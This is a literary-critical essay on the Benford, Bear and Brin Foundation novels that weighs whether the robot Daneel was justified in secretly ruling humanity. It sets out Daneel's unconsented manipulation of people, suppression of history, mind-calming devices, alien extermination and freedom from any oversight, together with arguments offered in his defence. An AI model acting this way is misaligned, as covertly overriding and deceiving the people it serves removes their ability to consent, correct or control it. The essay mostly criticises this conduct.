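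Daneel and Wanda stop the scheme before Seldon can go. They may have had good reasons, since Seldon was old and frail and the journey was dangerous. Still, five centuries later, when Daneel's own programme needs a human decision, he accepts one from Trevize.

### What real consent would have required

The robots would have had to tell people that they existed, what they had already done and what they feared. People would have needed advice from someone the robots had not taught or chosen. If people said no, the robots would have had to obey. People would also have had to be able to change their minds later, because one generation cannot reasonably bind all its descendants.

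Asking people for their consent would have been easiest at the beginning. When Giskard and Daneel devised their law, humanity lived on Earth and a few dozen other worlds, and everyone knew what a robot was. By Seldon's time neither is true. Daneel can fairly say that asking everyone is now almost impossible, but he and his followers have done a great deal to make it so.

The robots might have been able to obtain consent and still keep some secrets. Patients in a drug trial often agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and people might similarly have agreed to let the robots keep some things from them. The robots could also have confided in a small, regularly replaced group of humans from outside Daneel's circle and given them the power to stop him. This group could not have consented for everyone else, but it would have been far more independent than Seldon.

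Daneel's best reply is Cardozo's exception. If his diagnosis of chaos is right, the knowledge people would need to give informed consent could itself cause the kind of outbreak he wants to prevent. He therefore has to do what he thinks they would want if they were well.

Daneel could also argue that hardly any government has had the consent of the people it ruled. David Hume argued in 1748 that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation. He wrote that a poor man does not consent to his government by staying in the country, any more than a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. If Daneel's rule is illegitimate for lack of consent, so is the rule of every emperor of Trantor. Daneel at least hopes to give his power back to humanity once it has become Galaxia, which could then judge what the robots had done.

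The comparison with emperors helps Daneel less than it seems to, because people usually know who their emperor is and can conspire against him. People who have never heard of Daneel, whom Bear calls "a sort of one-robot Illuminati", cannot rebel against him. Galaxia could not judge him independently either, because he would have designed its mind, as he may have shaped Seldon's, and it would already have absorbed anyone who objected to joining.

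Cardozo's exception is harder to dismiss, but it applies only until the patient can answer. Seldon has known about robots for some forty years and has spent months reading an encyclopedia of the forbidden past, and he is still sane. Daneel could reply that Seldon is exceptional and that most people would not cope so well, but that would be a reason to choose his confidants carefully and begin with very few. Yet Dors, looking back on her marriage, thinks of Seldon as the one man in the cosmos who knew all about robots.

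## Whether the danger to humanity justified the harm done

A surgeon who cannot wait for a patient's consent may do only what the emergency requires. So even if Daneel could never have asked anyone for consent, he would still have to show that the danger to humanity was real and that the robots dealt with it with as little harm as they could. The robots' first victims, before the Empire, were not human.

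### A galaxy without aliens

Asimov's galaxy has twenty-five million inhabited planets and no intelligent natives. John W. Campbell, who published the first Foundation stories in his magazine, insisted that humans must be superior to any alien. The Asimov Reviews page on *Foundation's Fear* says that this attitude verged on racism, and that Asimov, a Jew writing during the Second World War, was uncomfortable with it. He avoided the problem by leaving aliens out. Benford explained their absence within the story by having robots travel ahead of the human settlers and destroy every other intelligent species.

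Joan of Arc and Voltaire discover this after they escape into Trantor's data network and find other minds already hiding there. These minds exist only as software, and Brin calls them "meme-creatures", or memes. According to Fandom's *Asimov Timeline*, a fan-written chronology no more reliable than the wiki's other pages, they fled to the area around Trantor during the slaughter and entered the network much later. In a review on the Ansible site, the critic David Langford describes them as parasites in the Empire's data, "full of hatred and yearning for revenge".

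The memes' quarrel is with the robots, and Seldon is useful to them because he needs help against his rival Lamurk. Fandom connects Lamurk's defeat with the revolts of Trantor's tiktoks. The memes then go further than Seldon agreed and attack Daneel's robots, but they spare Daneel. Asimov Reviews finds it plausible that they would break the agreement, but "forced" that they would let their chief enemy live. Benford had little choice, since Asimov had already shown Daneel alive five centuries later.

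The conflict ends when the memes go into exile outside the galaxy, along with the copies of Joan and Voltaire. In Brin's novel, Dors considers this a sensible precaution because such beings might have spoiled the Seldon Plan.

In *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize works out that psychohistory, and therefore the Plan, rests on the unstated assumption that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. In Benford's version, robots made that assumption true by killing the other intelligent species. The killing also gave some outsiders good cause to hate robots, so the robots may have created part of the danger from beyond the galaxy that Trevize expects Galaxia to face.

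One other species did survive into imperial times. In "Blind Alley", a 1945 story by Asimov, the Empire finds non-humans on a desert world and moves them to a comfortable planet, where they stop having children because they see no future in a galaxy that belongs to someone else. A minor official manipulates the paperwork so that they can escape to the Magellanic Clouds, two small neighbouring galaxies. Brin told the audience of Bear and colleagues that he was eager to bring this story back into the series, and he admired the official as an innovator who beat the system.

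These aliens harmed nobody and only wanted to leave. Later events, according to Fandom, are less reassuring. Humans settle in the larger Magellanic Cloud, meet the same species again and abandon the colony, and somebody then suppresses all the data. We cannot infer from one species how the others would have behaved, but the robots cleared the galaxy without waiting to find out about any of them.

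### Which robots did it, and under which law

Langford blames the First Law. In his reading, robots had to protect people from even potential harm, so they purged the galaxy before people reached it. The First Law protects only human beings. Suppose that sparing an alien civilization leaves a one-in-a-million chance that it will someday injure a settler, while destroying it leaves none. A robot that counts only human injuries must prefer to destroy the civilization, however large it is. The robot could try to keep settlers away from it, but this too would leave some risk.

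If Langford is right, the Zeroth Law is not to blame, and there is a serious problem with the Calvinians' position, because the original laws they want to preserve were enough to cause a series of genocides.

Asimov Reviews instead blames "a relentless campaign by R. Daneel Olivaw and the robots" to destroy humanity's potential rivals. The reviewer doesn't say which law the robots followed, but this sounds much more like the Zeroth, because the rivals threatened humanity as a species rather than individual settlers, and a robot would have to look centuries ahead to identify them. On this account, the Zeroth Law did terrible damage very early. After Giskard sacrificed Earth to make people spread out, robots who shared his law destroyed potential rivals across the galaxy to make room for them.

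Brin's novel gives a third account. According to Fandom, robot ships under "Auroran programming" flew ahead of the settlers to prepare planets for them, and the memes "will later claim" that this devastated the species already there. On this account, the aliens would have died as a side effect of turning their planets into farmland.

Aurora, Daneel's home planet, had a motive for sending such ships. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), Kelden Amadiro wants robots to prepare new worlds for Auroran colonists. If the ships came from his plan, humans gave the order and the Second Law made the robots obey. The First Law would not have stopped them, since no humans lived on those planets. This explanation doesn't require the Zeroth Law or any fear of aliens.

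In Brin's opening chapters, Seldon's encyclopedia reports rumours from the frontier of vast, mysterious explosions just beyond the farthest human explorers. Horis Antic, the soil official, also has evidence that something churned and ground up the soil of nearly every inhabited planet shortly before people arrived, as Carey explains in the NESFA review. On the few planets it missed, much unfamiliar life survives. Both kinds of evidence fit machines working just ahead of the settlers, but they would look much the same whoever had sent them.

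The dates slightly support Brin. Fandom lists the ships under the year of *Robots and Empire*, when Daneel and Giskard had only just devised the Zeroth Law. Giskard died that year, and Daneel can hardly have had a fleet. But the same entry covers the start of the robots' civil war, so it may combine events that were far apart in time.

In *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, Mark Rosenfelder calls it "a bit of a copout" to assign the extermination to other robot factions, because "basically the same morality" justifies the destruction of humanity's archives, which Seldon allowed in Brin's novel. In both cases robots remove something irreplaceable because it might one day endanger people. His point is that robots who destroy records for this reason are poorly placed to condemn those who exterminated aliens for it. This moral criticism seems right, but it doesn't settle who sent the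 ships that exterminated the aliens.

The memes are the main witnesses against Daneel, and as a species under attack they had little chance to learn which laws their attackers followed. In Bear's novel, Lodovik speaks of a fire that served humanity but not justice. This may not be independent evidence, because Lodovik carries part of Voltaire in his brain, and Voltaire had lived among the memes.

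Even on Brin's account, Daneel bears some blame if he knew about the ships and let them continue. Giskard did much the same when he let Mandamus's machine go on poisoning Earth. Daneel would not have broken any of the Four Laws, because none of them protects aliens. Human law on striking first is stricter. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that a country may strike first only when the need is immediate and overwhelming and leaves it no other choice. Killing strangers because they might become rivals does not come close to meeting that standard.

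### What the robots took from people

The robots also treated people as a source of danger, though they used gentler methods. Fandom lists historical amnesia, an illness called brain fever and "mentalic persuasion devices" as measures against chaos, and dates them to a thousand years after *Robots and Empire*, when settlers had filled the galaxy. It credits Daneel with "Encoding Laws" that limited artificial intelligence, but doesn't identify who ordered the other measures.

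The amnesia kept old ideas from starting new outbreaks and kept the robots hidden. In Brin's novel, Seldon recognises a few words in his encyclopedia, such as Rome, China and "Shake Spear", but he has never heard of Columbus, America or Einstein. *Pinocchio* and *Frankenstein* have survived as fairy tales, so people still tell stories about artificial beings, but they don't know that anyone ever built one.

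Because of this forgetting, chaos worlds could not learn from earlier ones, and Seldon had to develop psychohistory without the early history of his own species. Daneel had that history all along, but he hands it over only when Seldon is too old to do difficult mathematics, as a task to occupy his last months.

Robots probably began the amnesia, but humans helped to maintain it. The law banned archives, and according to Fandom, imperial historians reshaped the past to suit themselves about six thousand years into the imperial calendar. Rosenfelder doubts that erasing Earth from the record was necessary. He points out that the robots could have posted guards from Gaia around the solar system or moved to a less famous planet. Either would have been far easier than removing every mention of Earth from twenty-five million worlds.

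Daneel is more clearly responsible for the limits on invention, since his Encoding Laws would explain why the Empire has tiktoks but no more intelligent machines. Humans later took over much of this work too. As First Minister, Seldon himself gave the orders against chaos worlds, though Daneel had recommended him for the post.

Inventions that were never made are hard to count, but Seldon's mail gives some idea of the waste. Once or twice a year, an amateur on a distant planet sends him a letter that shows real talent, and he has found several of his closest colleagues this way. They were lucky to share his interest. He thinks of the rest of the galaxy as a quadrillion "dull embers".

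Brain fever may partly explain why the people in Brin's novel are dull. Rosenfelder describes them as "a bit dim", with brains that overheat if they get brighter. If the robots spread an illness that slows people's minds, they cannot also use that slowness as proof that people need looking after.

Daneel very probably ordered the orbiting persuasion devices, which calm people before unrest can build. The devices use Giskard's mental powers, and Brin makes clear that Daneel decides which other robots receive those powers.

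A scene in the palace gardens suggests what living under such devices might be like. Seldon admires a bed of lichen-like shrubs that grow and shrink according to mathematical rules. The gardener has added parasites that eat them back, and Seldon realises that the garden needs this to stay healthy. Then he notices gaps where nothing ever grows, despite plenty of light and food. Each tendril reaches towards a gap and then happens to turn away. A person calmed by the devices would likewise feel a change of mood rather than a barrier.

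The devices undermine one of Daneel's best arguments, that most people in the Empire live contentedly. With the devices in place, people would probably seem content whether or not the Empire suited them. The robots put devices around healthy planets as well as sick ones, and kept them there through the long early period when outbreaks were rare.

### An illness or a growing species

All these measures would be easier to defend if chaos were a disease that robots could only contain. Brin's rival explanation is that humanity was outgrowing its infancy. He told the audience of Bear and colleagues that the peaceful Empire was "a perfect Petri dish" for people ready to attempt what the novelist Vernor Vinge called the singularity. This is a point at which minds improve so quickly that nobody can predict what they will do next. Brin said some worlds would go mad in the attempt, but sooner or later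 one would succeed and leave the robots behind.

On that view, the violence comes from failed attempts at something worthwhile, and the robots make success less likely each time they crush an attempt. They would also have reason to fear success, because they could not protect people whose actions they could no longer foresee.

Earth's history counts against Brin's explanation, because its periods of chaos came before the robots had built any crib. The pattern is also old within the Empire. Fandom records a renaissance on the planet Lingane that collapsed after eight years, more than three thousand years before Seldon. A species that was growing up should also be getting cleverer, but Seldon's encyclopedia suggests that humanity was getting less clever. However, brain fever might explain the decline, and all the evidence from the encyclopedia comes through Daneel.

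The rising number of outbreaks fits Brin's explanation, since a child strains harder against a crib as it grows. But it fits a disease equally well if the robots' quarantine is failing. According to Fandom, Daneel's secret genetic experiments produced the human mentalics, whose sudden appearance would otherwise look like a species changing by itself.

The evidence from Antic's soils is the most interesting because neither Daneel nor the rebels supplied it. When Seldon lays Antic's map over his own chart of chaos worlds, his computer reports a "fifteen percent causation-correlation". Carey notes that the chaos worlds tend to be those the planet-preparing machines missed. Perhaps something in the native life carries the disease or makes people more vulnerable to it. Or perhaps people who grow up among strange plants and animals are more curious, and tire sooner of a society designed for dull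 people. Even if the figure means that soil explains fifteen percent of the differences between planets, something else must explain the other eighty-five.

The two explanations may both be true. Asimov Reviews takes Brin to mean that people who overcame the infection could "break through" to a more advanced state and absorb Gaia instead of being absorbed. Humanity would then be both ill and still maturing. The robots would have been right about the disease but wrong to contain it instead of seeking a cure, because humanity could develop further if it recovered.

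### What would decide between them

The obvious test is a stricter version of Lodovik's proposal, in which the robots leave some chaos worlds entirely alone by switching off the devices, withdrawing their agents and stopping all travel. If all of those worlds still collapsed, the disease explanation would be much stronger. If some survived, the robots' interference would look like part of the cause.

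The test would have to be very large. Lodovik gives worlds that the robots merely calm one chance in a thousand of surviving. If worlds left alone had the same chance, the robots would need to watch about three thousand of them to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one survive. A quadrillion people live on twenty-five million planets, an average of forty million per planet, so the test would put about 120 billion people at risk.

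Seldon could try something safer by comparing his chart with old shipping records, as he did with Antic's soils. A disease should follow travellers from planet to planet, but so should exciting ideas and Daneel's agents, so a match would not by itself point to disease.

A medical test would be more informative and much less dangerous. Doctors could look for the infection itself, cure a few volunteers and see whether the volunteers could then think boldly without losing their judgement. If they could, the robots would no longer have a reason to keep everyone else dull. But this would take inventive doctors, and the Empire discourages them. The doctors who made Seldon younger work on Ktlina, behind a quarantine fleet, and according to Fandom, chaos destroys their renaissance within the year.

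## Whether the trilogy condemns or vindicates Daneel

Nobody in the three novels tests whether chaos is an infection, so the trilogy never establishes whether Daneel was treating an illness or stunting humanity. Each author still had opinions about Daneel and explained his own approach to Asimov's robots. Brin, who wrote the last book, ended it with a bet about Daneel's plan.

### Asimov's second thoughts, as Brin tells them

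Brin did not think that he was attacking Asimov. He told the audience of Bear and colleagues that Asimov had argued with himself for decades, and that each big addition to the Foundation series repaired a fault in the one before. In Brin's telling there were four stages:

1. Psychohistory makes the future predictable. But small disturbances would sooner or later throw the forecasts off.
2. The Second Foundation corrects the disturbances. But it leaves humanity under a secret, hereditary aristocracy.
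3. Robots stand behind the Second Foundation and keep it honest. But now the servants control their masters.
4. Gaia, extended into Galaxia, raises humanity above its servants by making it one mind. But this seems to put a permanent end to human individuality.

Brin was sure that Asimov would have noticed the last problem and added a fifth stage if he had lived. If Brin was right, the new trilogy continues Asimov's own argument, and Asimov was himself heading toward a verdict against Galaxia. In his January 2015 essay, Brin hoped that readers would finish his novel convinced that Asimov had been going the same way.

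The publication history is less tidy. Seldon mentions a second Foundation in the earliest story, published in 1942, but the Mule, who causes the disturbance it is supposed to repair, first appeared three years later. He is a mutant who conquers the first Foundation by altering people's emotions. Similarly, Gaia appears in *Foundation's Edge* (1982), but Trevize doesn't find Daneel behind it until *Foundation and Earth* (1986).

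John Jenkins, who writes Asimov Reviews, describes much the same sequence but attributes it to a loss of suspense. Once readers know that psychohistory works, they know the Foundation will win. Asimov's editor, Campbell, therefore insisted on the Mule. The Second Foundation beat the Mule, which restored the plan but removed the suspense again. So Asimov eventually brought in Gaia, which was strong enough to beat both Foundations.

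These explanations lead to different fifth stages. Asimov would have looked for a way to save individuality from Galaxia if his conscience troubled him, but he would have given Galaxia an enemy if he needed suspense. He had begun to do the latter, since *Foundation and Earth* ends with talk of invaders from other galaxies. He may have had both motives, but Brin's account includes only the troubled conscience, which is more flattering to Asimov.

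Brin also told the Riverside audience that Asimov had always made exceptions to rule by the few. His examples were Terminus, a lively, rather American place, and *The Stars, Like Dust* (1951), which ends by celebrating the United States Constitution. The second example is weak because Asimov put in the Constitution at an editor's insistence and later regretted it, as Zachary Reger's *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* notes.

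### Benford on control, Bear on tragedy

Benford's shorter explanation of why Asimov joined his two series was that both are about control, of robots in one and of history in the other. When Asimov combined them, he put the robots in control of history. Benford called the result a conspiracy theory and said that anyone who fixes things with one conspiracy will probably need another. He predicted that Brin would have to call his novel *Third Foundation*.

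The joke also raises a serious concern about Daneel, because nobody oversees him. The Second Foundation watches over the First, and he watches over both.

Benford traced the conspiracies to the Marxism that was fashionable among intellectuals in Asimov's youth. The critic Carl Freedman objected from the audience that Marxists believe nearly the opposite, that history happens behind the backs of the people who think they are making it. Freedman's description fits Seldon very well, whether or not it is right about Marxism.

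Daneel's job is also harder to defend because Benford's novel makes the Empire a self-learning system, which as a whole learns things that none of its members know. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about markets in 1945, when he argued that no central planner could gather all the scattered knowledge that prices reflect. If Benford's Empire works like this, even Daneel, with twenty thousand years of experience, lacks some of what the Empire has learned. He could destroy part of that knowledge without noticing, for instance by crushing a renaissance. Psychohistory might let him read more of it, but he needed a human being to develop psychohistory.

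Bear cared more about individuals than about the system they lived in. He told the Riverside audience that he wanted to write something like a John Grisham thriller set on Trantor, about how people react when historical forces hit them. In his essay on Asimov's robots, he takes the same approach to Daneel, calling him "neither human nor entirely robot" and describing him as burdened by history.

A tragic figure can still be in the wrong. Creon, in Sophocles' *Antigone*, sincerely wants to protect his city, but he should not have walled up his niece alive. Bear doesn't excuse the Zeroth Law, and says that Asimov was well aware of its "dire implications". But he makes it hard for readers to feel superior to Daneel, closing with the thought that we are no better than the robots and that our own discovery of the Zeroth Law may have led to our fall from grace. He doesn't explain this, but presumably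 he means that people, whose brains don't burn out under the strain as a robot's can, have also sacrificed others for the supposed good of humanity.

Bear also attributes the disaster in *Frankenstein* to the scientist's failure to give his creature a moral education. Daneel had a better start, with Elijah Baley as a friend, but what he was taught about humanity as a whole came largely from one metaphor Baley used on his deathbed.

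The trilogy does not seem to condemn Daneel. The New Yorker, in a line that Brin reprints on his website, called the three novels "a deeply affectionate work of literary deconstruction". Asimov's widow, Janet, said she liked the last one a lot.

### How far Asimov approved of Galaxia

Asimov gave Daneel's plan considerable support. Reger finds a preference for political unity throughout Asimov's fiction and in his opinions. In 1987 a reader complained about stories in which the United States gives up its independence to some larger union. Asimov replied in an editorial that the real choice was between remote officials and the local bully, and concluded, "I vote for the distant bureaucrat."

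Daneel is about the most distant bureaucrat imaginable, although Asimov did at least expect to vote.

Reger reads Asimov as having lost faith in empires as he grew older. The Foundation is heroic in the 1940s stories but warlike by the 1980s. Galaxia offers unity without an emperor. The people of Gaia keep their own awareness while taking part in the common mind, and Reger compares this to Plato's idea that a city, like a soul, should pursue a single rational purpose. Meeting Daneel eases Trevize's worries about having chosen Galaxia.

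Other parts of the same novels suggest that Asimov had doubts. Gizmodo's retrospective on *Foundation and Earth* stresses how strongly Trevize recoils from losing his individuality, and says the series arguably reaches a dead end there. Jenkins points out that Asimov's early story "Green Patches" uses much the same idea, but presents the shared planetary mind as repellent.

In the closing lines of *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize says that humanity will be safe if no other intelligence troubles it for a few more centuries. After all, he adds, "it is not as though we had the enemy already here among us". He feels a twinge of trouble as he speaks and does not look down to meet the eyes of a child named Fallom, according to the passage quoted on Fandom's *Foundation and Earth* page.

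Fallom comes from Solaria, whose people have altered themselves so much that they hardly consider themselves the same species as everyone else. Daneel's brain is wearing out, and he intends to merge it with Fallom's so that he can survive until Galaxia is established. If Fallom is the enemy, Daneel is about to share his mind with the enemy while he decides humanity's future. Asimov never wrote the sequel that would have explained this. But if he had been wholly content with Daneel's plan, he would probably have chosen another ending, and Rosenfelder also concludes that Asimov did not intend Gaia as his last word.

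The new novelists found two doubts already in Asimov, one about absorbing everybody into a single mind and one about what Daneel might become. They added the accusations that robots exterminated aliens and put devices around every planet to calm its people. Nobody in Asimov's books accuses robots of either, though his Daneel does conceal Earth and manage Seldon. The case against Galaxia doesn't depend on these additions, but anyone who condemns Daneel for the exterminations or the calming devices is using evidence that other writers supplied after Asimov's death.

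### The meeting on Earth

At the end of *Foundation's Triumph*, everyone in the quarrel has a reason to be on Earth. The Calvinians have brought Seldon there to send him into the future, and Dors is fighting for the cyborgs. Wanda has tracked her grandfather there to take him safely home, and Daneel must stop the Calvinians from keeping Seldon.

Brin uses the meeting to revise one more of Asimov's stories. Joseph Schwartz, the accidental time traveller of *Pebble in the Sky*, saves a great many lives. Don Webb, in *David Brin's Foundation's Triumph* (2003), complains that Brin turns Schwartz into an unwitting puppet and his adventure into another instance of Daneel's "ubiquitous string-pulling".

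Wanda helps Daneel stop the Calvinians, which is odd because Seldon, had he made the journey, could have spoken against the scheme that will make her life's work obsolete. Unlike Seldon, she still expects his Plan to be running five centuries later, and she apparently does not know what Daneel plans for the Second Foundation.

Seldon and Daneel then have the conversation Seldon has wanted since the first chapter, when he kept telling himself he was finished and thought psychohistory would prove useless in the long run. Galaxia now looks likely to prevail, and he has become more hopeful. He tells Daneel that the second Empire will include both Galaxia and the two Foundations, still following his Plan. He proposes a bet on this. If he is right, people will still be publishing new editions of the *Encyclopedia Galactica* in a thousand years.

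The encyclopedia is a peculiar thing for Seldon to bet on, because it was only his pretext for settling Terminus, and he expected his followers to discover this within fifty years. But it suits his purpose, because an encyclopedia depends on there being separate people, some of whom know things that the others don't. A member of Galaxia could draw on the memory of the whole galaxy and would have little use for a reference book.

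The Calvinians had wanted Seldon to judge Daneel, but he offers a prediction instead, as a bet. He says, in effect, that Daneel has underestimated people, not that he has been wicked, and he leaves Daneel free to carry on, as Asimov's later plot requires. Seldon will be dead long before the bet can be settled, so only Daneel has any chance of learning who won.

Daneel may yet face a judgement of the other kind. Jenkins looks forward to a sequel, set after *Foundation and Earth*, in which people from Daneel's past suddenly confront him. This implies someone else reaches the time the Calvinians wanted Seldon to visit.

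### Who wins the bet

Asimov had answered Seldon's question long before Brin asked it. The first chapter of *Foundation* (1951) opens with an extract from the *Encyclopedia Galactica*. A footnote says that the extract comes from the 116th edition, published on Terminus in 1020 of the Foundation Era, and is quoted with the publishers' permission. The era begins with the settlement of Terminus, at about the time of Seldon's death, and Trevize chooses Galaxia in 498. So more than five centuries after his choice, some people were still writing articles for others to read, and somebody still owned the rights to them.

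Brin opens his novel with an entry from the 117th edition of the Encyclopedia Galactica, dated 1054. The date is more than a thousand years after the conversation on Earth, so Seldon wins the wager on the terms he proposed.

This is stronger evidence than it might seem. The entry is wrong about Seldon's last months, which it describes as uneventful, with Seldon satisfied with his work and sure of the future. In the novel, two sets of captors carry him around the galaxy and he doubts nearly everything. But the entry's publication in 1054 is an event, and under the three novelists' rule, events must stand.

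Asimov cannot have meant the footnote as a comment on Galaxia, which he invented about thirty years later. But he kept using the extracts in the two prequels he wrote after *Foundation and Earth*, though he could easily have dropped them. Perhaps he wanted to leave open a future without Galaxia, or just liked writing the extracts.

An encyclopedia doesn't prove that Galaxia failed. It fits Seldon's own expectation that Galaxia and the Foundations would exist side by side. Galaxia might also be late, in which case the edition of 1054 could be one of the last. If the encyclopedists began early in the era, 116 editions by 1020 works out at about one every nine years, and the next took thirty-four. (Brin may simply have picked the next number and a later date.)

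The errors in the entry are more troubling. Its writers believe that Seldon died in serene confidence, so a thousand years later they still don't know what happened to him on Earth. Galaxia was supposed to give humanity its memory back, so either it doesn't exist in 1054 or it isn't sharing what it remembers with the people on Terminus. This evidence suggests that humans have kept their separate minds, as Seldon hoped, but haven't recovered the knowledge of their past that the Calvinians of Brin's original plan most wanted them to have.

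Losing the bet would not discredit everything Daneel has done, either. It would show that people could survive as individuals for a thousand years after he had judged that they needed to merge. He could still argue that they would never have lasted that long without the robots' Empire. The bet is about his forecast, so it would not settle whether his past actions involving the aliens and the calming devices were right.

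### The denouement and Brin's later essays

Brin left the story open on purpose. In the afterword he said that he could imagine a sequel, by himself or by someone else. Webb, who had read the afterword, asked him to spare readers one. Brin had also promised readers something extra, and he later offered a "special denouement" on his website for anyone who wondered whether loose ends remained. Despite its name, it is a rough beginning for another novel. It shows that he regarded the dispute between Seldon and Daneel as unfinished, but it stands outside the three books that he and his colleagues had agreed to write, and a reader can judge the wager without it.

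Brin has also applied the novel to real machines. In 2018 he discussed three laws of algorithms proposed by Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. Balkin's laws would oblige the people who operate algorithms to deal fairly with their customers and give companies duties to the wider public. Brin approved of the aims but, citing his work on *Foundation's Triumph* as his qualification, thought the proposal lacked the ranking that makes Asimov's laws work. He preferred a set of ranked laws for corporations by Larry Hart, a reader of his blog, in which a company must first do no harm, then fulfil its charter, then stay in business. He conceded that nobody could obey the first law without some way to measure harm, a difficulty Daneel shares. In an essay of January 2015 he had argued that people would have to persuade robots to accept such laws, and could do so only by imposing them on corporations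 first. *AIlien Minds* (Brin, 2026) is a book about artificial intelligence, which he has been updating almost monthly.

### What reviewers made of Daneel

Reviewers disagree about the ending partly because they disagree about what happens in it. Jenkins thinks humanity escapes from Galaxia. Webb thinks humanity joins it and the Foundations keep individuality alive inside it. Carey thinks that Daneel appears to have won, and that the remaining hope is that the Foundation will prove more robust than Daneel or Seldon believed. Webb's summary is closest to what Seldon says, because Seldon expects Galaxia to exist. Carey describes where things stand on the last page. Jenkins describes a future that has yet to be written, as he acknowledges by listing the failure of Gaia among the stories still to come.

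Jenkins says he will love the book forever for providing a way out of Gaia, which he thinks most fans dislike. He finds Brin's alternative more like Asimov than Gaia was, since it puts inventive individuals back at the centre and rests on trust in humanity to improve. But the alternative depends on people overcoming the chaos infection, which nobody in the novel cures. Although Jenkins dislikes Daneel's plan, he thinks Brin shows Daneel "to advantage".

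Rosenfelder takes a darker view of Daneel. He thinks that Daneel's constant politeness only brings out the "increasing creepiness" of what the robots do. Rosenfelder read the novel in manuscript because Brin had seen his earlier essay on psychohistory and asked for comments. He reports that Brin made very few changes.

The first chapter supports Daneel. Three robots guard the dying Seldon while he records his messages for Terminus. They leave the studio as soon as he finishes the last one, and one of them bows and whispers that Daneel has urgent work for them but promises to visit "before the end". The farewell is courteous, but it shows that Seldon was considered worth guarding only until the recordings were finished. He isn't offended. He likes bluntness, still has the nurse Daneel chose, and thinks the word "person" suits Daneel better than it suits most people.

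Rosenfelder also suspects that Daneel appeals to a wish for comfort. A being who watches over humanity for twenty thousand years is close to God, and people who have given up one God may want to make another. The simulated Joan of Arc tells Dors that France is a wasteland and Christianity long forgotten, so she will settle for Daneel as the nearest thing to God. Her praise is therefore poor evidence of his goodness. Seldon's affection is better evidence, but Daneel has spent decades earning it for his own purposes. Dors's decision to leave Daneel counts against him, because she knew him from working as his agent and had nothing to gain by leaving.

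Rosenfelder considers the hopeful ending sentimental "First Foundation jingoism". He asks how the arrogant Foundation of Trevize's day becomes something that could absorb Gaia, which Brin doesn't show. This is a serious objection to Jenkins's version of the future. It matters less to the bet, because Seldon can win even if the Foundation stays arrogant, as long as its people keep thinking for themselves.

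Webb grants that Brin takes on the right problems, such as the gap between morality and the Three Laws, but complains that he does little more than restate those problems. This is partly fair, since Brin leaves the choice between Galaxia and individual freedom roughly where Asimov left it. But Dors's complaint about consent goes beyond Asimov's characters, who argue about whether the Zeroth Law is workable. Lodovik behaves decently with no laws at all, which raises the question of whether robots need them, and Asimov's robots could hardly have raised that.

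Webb's other objection counts against Daneel as well as Brin. Webb says that if Daneel is behind Schwartz's adventure and nearly everything else, all of future history becomes a "meaningless charade". He is criticising the plot, but people in the story could say the same about their lives if they found out about Daneel's role.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the human characters as bland as robots, in a galaxy where people have become "impotent, amnesiac creator-gods". Brin could hardly dispute that description of humanity, since he had said much the same about Asimov's universe. He might defend the blandness as realistic because the robots have dampened people's curiosity, but bland characters still risk boring readers.

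Olson liked the book much more. He admired the quarrels among the robots, which he thought would have happened just as Brin describes, but he called the chaos disease the weakest part of the trilogy and wished the novels had left the lack of progress unexplained. That would have made the story neater and the verdict simpler, because without the disease Daneel would have no good excuse for discouraging invention and the novels would plainly condemn him. Olson saw in the ending a hint that humanity might not have to accept any master for its own good, and he was pleased that Seldon, whom he considered the real hero, has the last word.

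Only Kirkus Reviews comes close to vindicating Daneel, by calling him "wise" in a plot summary. Carey's judgement fits the novel best. She believes Daneel had the best of motives but was wrong, and she calls his Gaia plan "rather horrifying, but very safe". While on Earth, Seldon seems to reach a similar opinion, since he remains Daneel's friend but bets against him.

Before the trilogy, Asimov's *Forward the Foundation* included an encyclopedia entry on Eto Demerzel, the name Daneel used as First Minister. According to the entry, the traditional view is that he was one more ruthless oppressor, while revisionist historians call his rule a benevolent despotism. The entry gives no hint that he was a robot.
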